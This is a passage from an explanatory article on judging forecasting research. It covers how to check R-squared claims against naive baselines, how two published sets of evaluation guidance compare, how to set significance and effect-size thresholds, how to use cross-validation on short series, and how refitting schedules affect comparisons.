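A paper should also report failed models. Gogas's software gives a standard verdict of "no usable model" when a model doesn't beat the baseline or its lead could easily be chance. He advises users to read this as "not shown on this sample", because a short test often misses real signals.

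### Checking a paper that gives only R-squared

A reader can often check a claim without rerunning the model. R-squared is one minus the model's MSE divided by the reference's MSE. If the model and the naive forecast have the same test data and the same reference, the reference cancels:

$$\text{skill over naive} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{naive}}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2_{\text{model}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{naive}}}.$$

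The invented abstract at the start claimed an R-squared of 0.84. Suppose a reader downloads the data, scores the naive forecast at the same horizon and gets 0.86. Then

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.84}{1 - 0.86} = 1 - \frac{0.16}{0.14} \approx -0.14 .$$

The network's mean squared error (MSE) is 14% higher than that of the naive forecast, which copies the last value, and its RMSE is 7% higher. The claim of "12% better than an LSTM" can still be true. If it means a 12% lower MSE, the LSTM's MSE was 30% higher than the naive forecast's.

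If the test data aren't available, the baseline can be roughly checked using the correlation $\rho$ between values one horizon apart. On a long test set from a stationary series, the naive forecast has an R-squared of about $2\rho - 1$, so a model with an R-squared of 0.84 beats the naive forecast only if $\rho$ is below 0.92. The same formula works for the seasonal naive forecast if $\rho$ is the correlation between values one season apart.

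Calculating the two R-squared values with different means can reverse the answer. Suppose the abstract's 0.84 uses the test mean, and the squared deviations from the training mean are 20% larger. With the training mean, the same network would score 1 − 0.16/1.2, or about 0.87. Comparing that with the naive forecast's 0.86 would give a skill of about +0.05 instead of −0.14. The formula also fails if "R-squared" is really a squared correlation or an average over several folds.

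Rounding matters most when both scores are close to 1. With scores of 0.84 and 0.86, the unrounded skill could be from −0.22 to −0.07, so the network is less accurate than the baseline throughout that range. If both scores are 0.99, the skill could be from −2 to 0.67, and the reader needs more decimal places to tell which forecast is better.

### Two sets of guidance

Hewamalage and colleagues wrote for machine-learning researchers, and Aitken and colleagues for the people who produce, fund and distribute weather forecasts. Both want simple baselines, no leakage and some measure of uncertainty, but they differ on several points:

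| | Hewamalage and colleagues | Aitken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | The simplest suitable ones, such as the naive and seasonal naive forecasts | Climatology or the naive forecast, plus leading open-source models |
| Data | Enough datasets to support a general claim | The event and region that matter to the farmers |
| Error measures | Whatever suits the data | The preferred measure and all the standard ones |
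| Short records | Ordinary cross-validation, if the model's errors are uncorrelated | Cross-validation, with a full account of how it affected the choice of model |
| Target changed after the results | No specific advice | Results for both definitions |

The differences come mostly from the purpose. A paper that proposes a general method needs to test it on many datasets, while a farmer needs evidence about local rain. Comparing with the best free forecast would improve research papers too, because beating the seasonal naive forecast is no longer much of an achievement.

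Hewamalage and colleagues support their advice with their own experiments, such as the better ARIMA model for ETTh1 and the repeated runs of FiLM. Aitken and colleagues rely on established practice and invented cases, and they present their rules as a starting point for discussion. They also go further by recommending that forecasters register live forecasts before the outcome is known. A company that wants to keep its forecasts private can publish a hash, a short code it can later use to prove the forecast hasn't changed.

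### Where the advice conflicts

**Tests and effect sizes.** Gogas's software labels a model useful only if its RMSE is at least 10% below the baseline's and the difference is significant at the 5% level. The significance test guards against luck and the 10% threshold against trivial gains, but a fixed threshold is too rigid. In his weak-signal simulation, even a perfect model's RMSE would be only 2.5% below the naive forecast's, so it could meet the 10% threshold only by chance.

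A better rule is to decide in step 1 how large a gain would be useful, and then compare the interval with that threshold. If the whole interval is above the threshold, the model is useful. If the whole interval is below it, the gain is too small to matter, even if it is statistically significant. If the interval includes the threshold, the test is inconclusive.

Hewamalage and colleagues cite the forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa, who argues that a single forecast can't be the best on every measure, so judging it on several is unfair. Aitken and colleagues worry more that a researcher will report only the measure that favors the model.

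A sensible compromise, proposed in a preprint by Hewamalage and colleagues, is to choose one main measure and use the others as a check. For example, in Islam and Mohammed's results, the neural network DeepAR came first on their main measure, which uses squared errors, but fourth on MASE, where the top four were within 1% of each other. Its first place is therefore little help in choosing among the four if large errors aren't especially harmful.

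Strict testing rules are hard to apply to short series. With ten years of monthly data, a researcher who sets aside two years for tuning and two for the final test has 24 test months, too few to detect most real improvements. Corrections for multiple comparisons make detection even harder. In Gogas's strong-signal simulation, one such correction lowered the detection rate from 36% to 31%.

Cross-validation makes better use of a short series, but Aitken and colleagues warn that climate researchers have inflated their reported skill by using the same cross-validated scores to choose a model and to report its performance. A researcher can use cross-validation to choose the model and keep the last part of the series for a single test. Testing on many similar series also helps, and a standard model with default settings needs no tuning period. If the interval is still wide, the researcher should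 report an inconclusive result, because relaxing the rules won't add information.

Refitting every model at every origin is closest to what many forecasters do in practice, but it can take too much computation for large networks, so researchers often refit those only occasionally. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) compares different intervals between complete refits.

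Researchers can also save computing time by using fewer origins. *The Nixtlaverse* refits at each of its three origins, and Islam and Mohammed retrained five models at each of their eight. When Islam and Mohammed repeated their comparison at a 12-month horizon, they left out one foundation model that took about 50 times longer per series than the others. They disclosed the omission and noted that the model had ranked 20th of 25 at six months, so leaving it out was unlikely to affect the top of the ranking.

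The fairest refitting schedule is the one that users of each model would follow, as long as the paper states it. If exponential smoothing is refitted every week and the network only once a year, the test compares each model together with its schedule, so it can't isolate the effect of architecture. The naive forecast requires no fitting, so it should use the latest value available at each origin.
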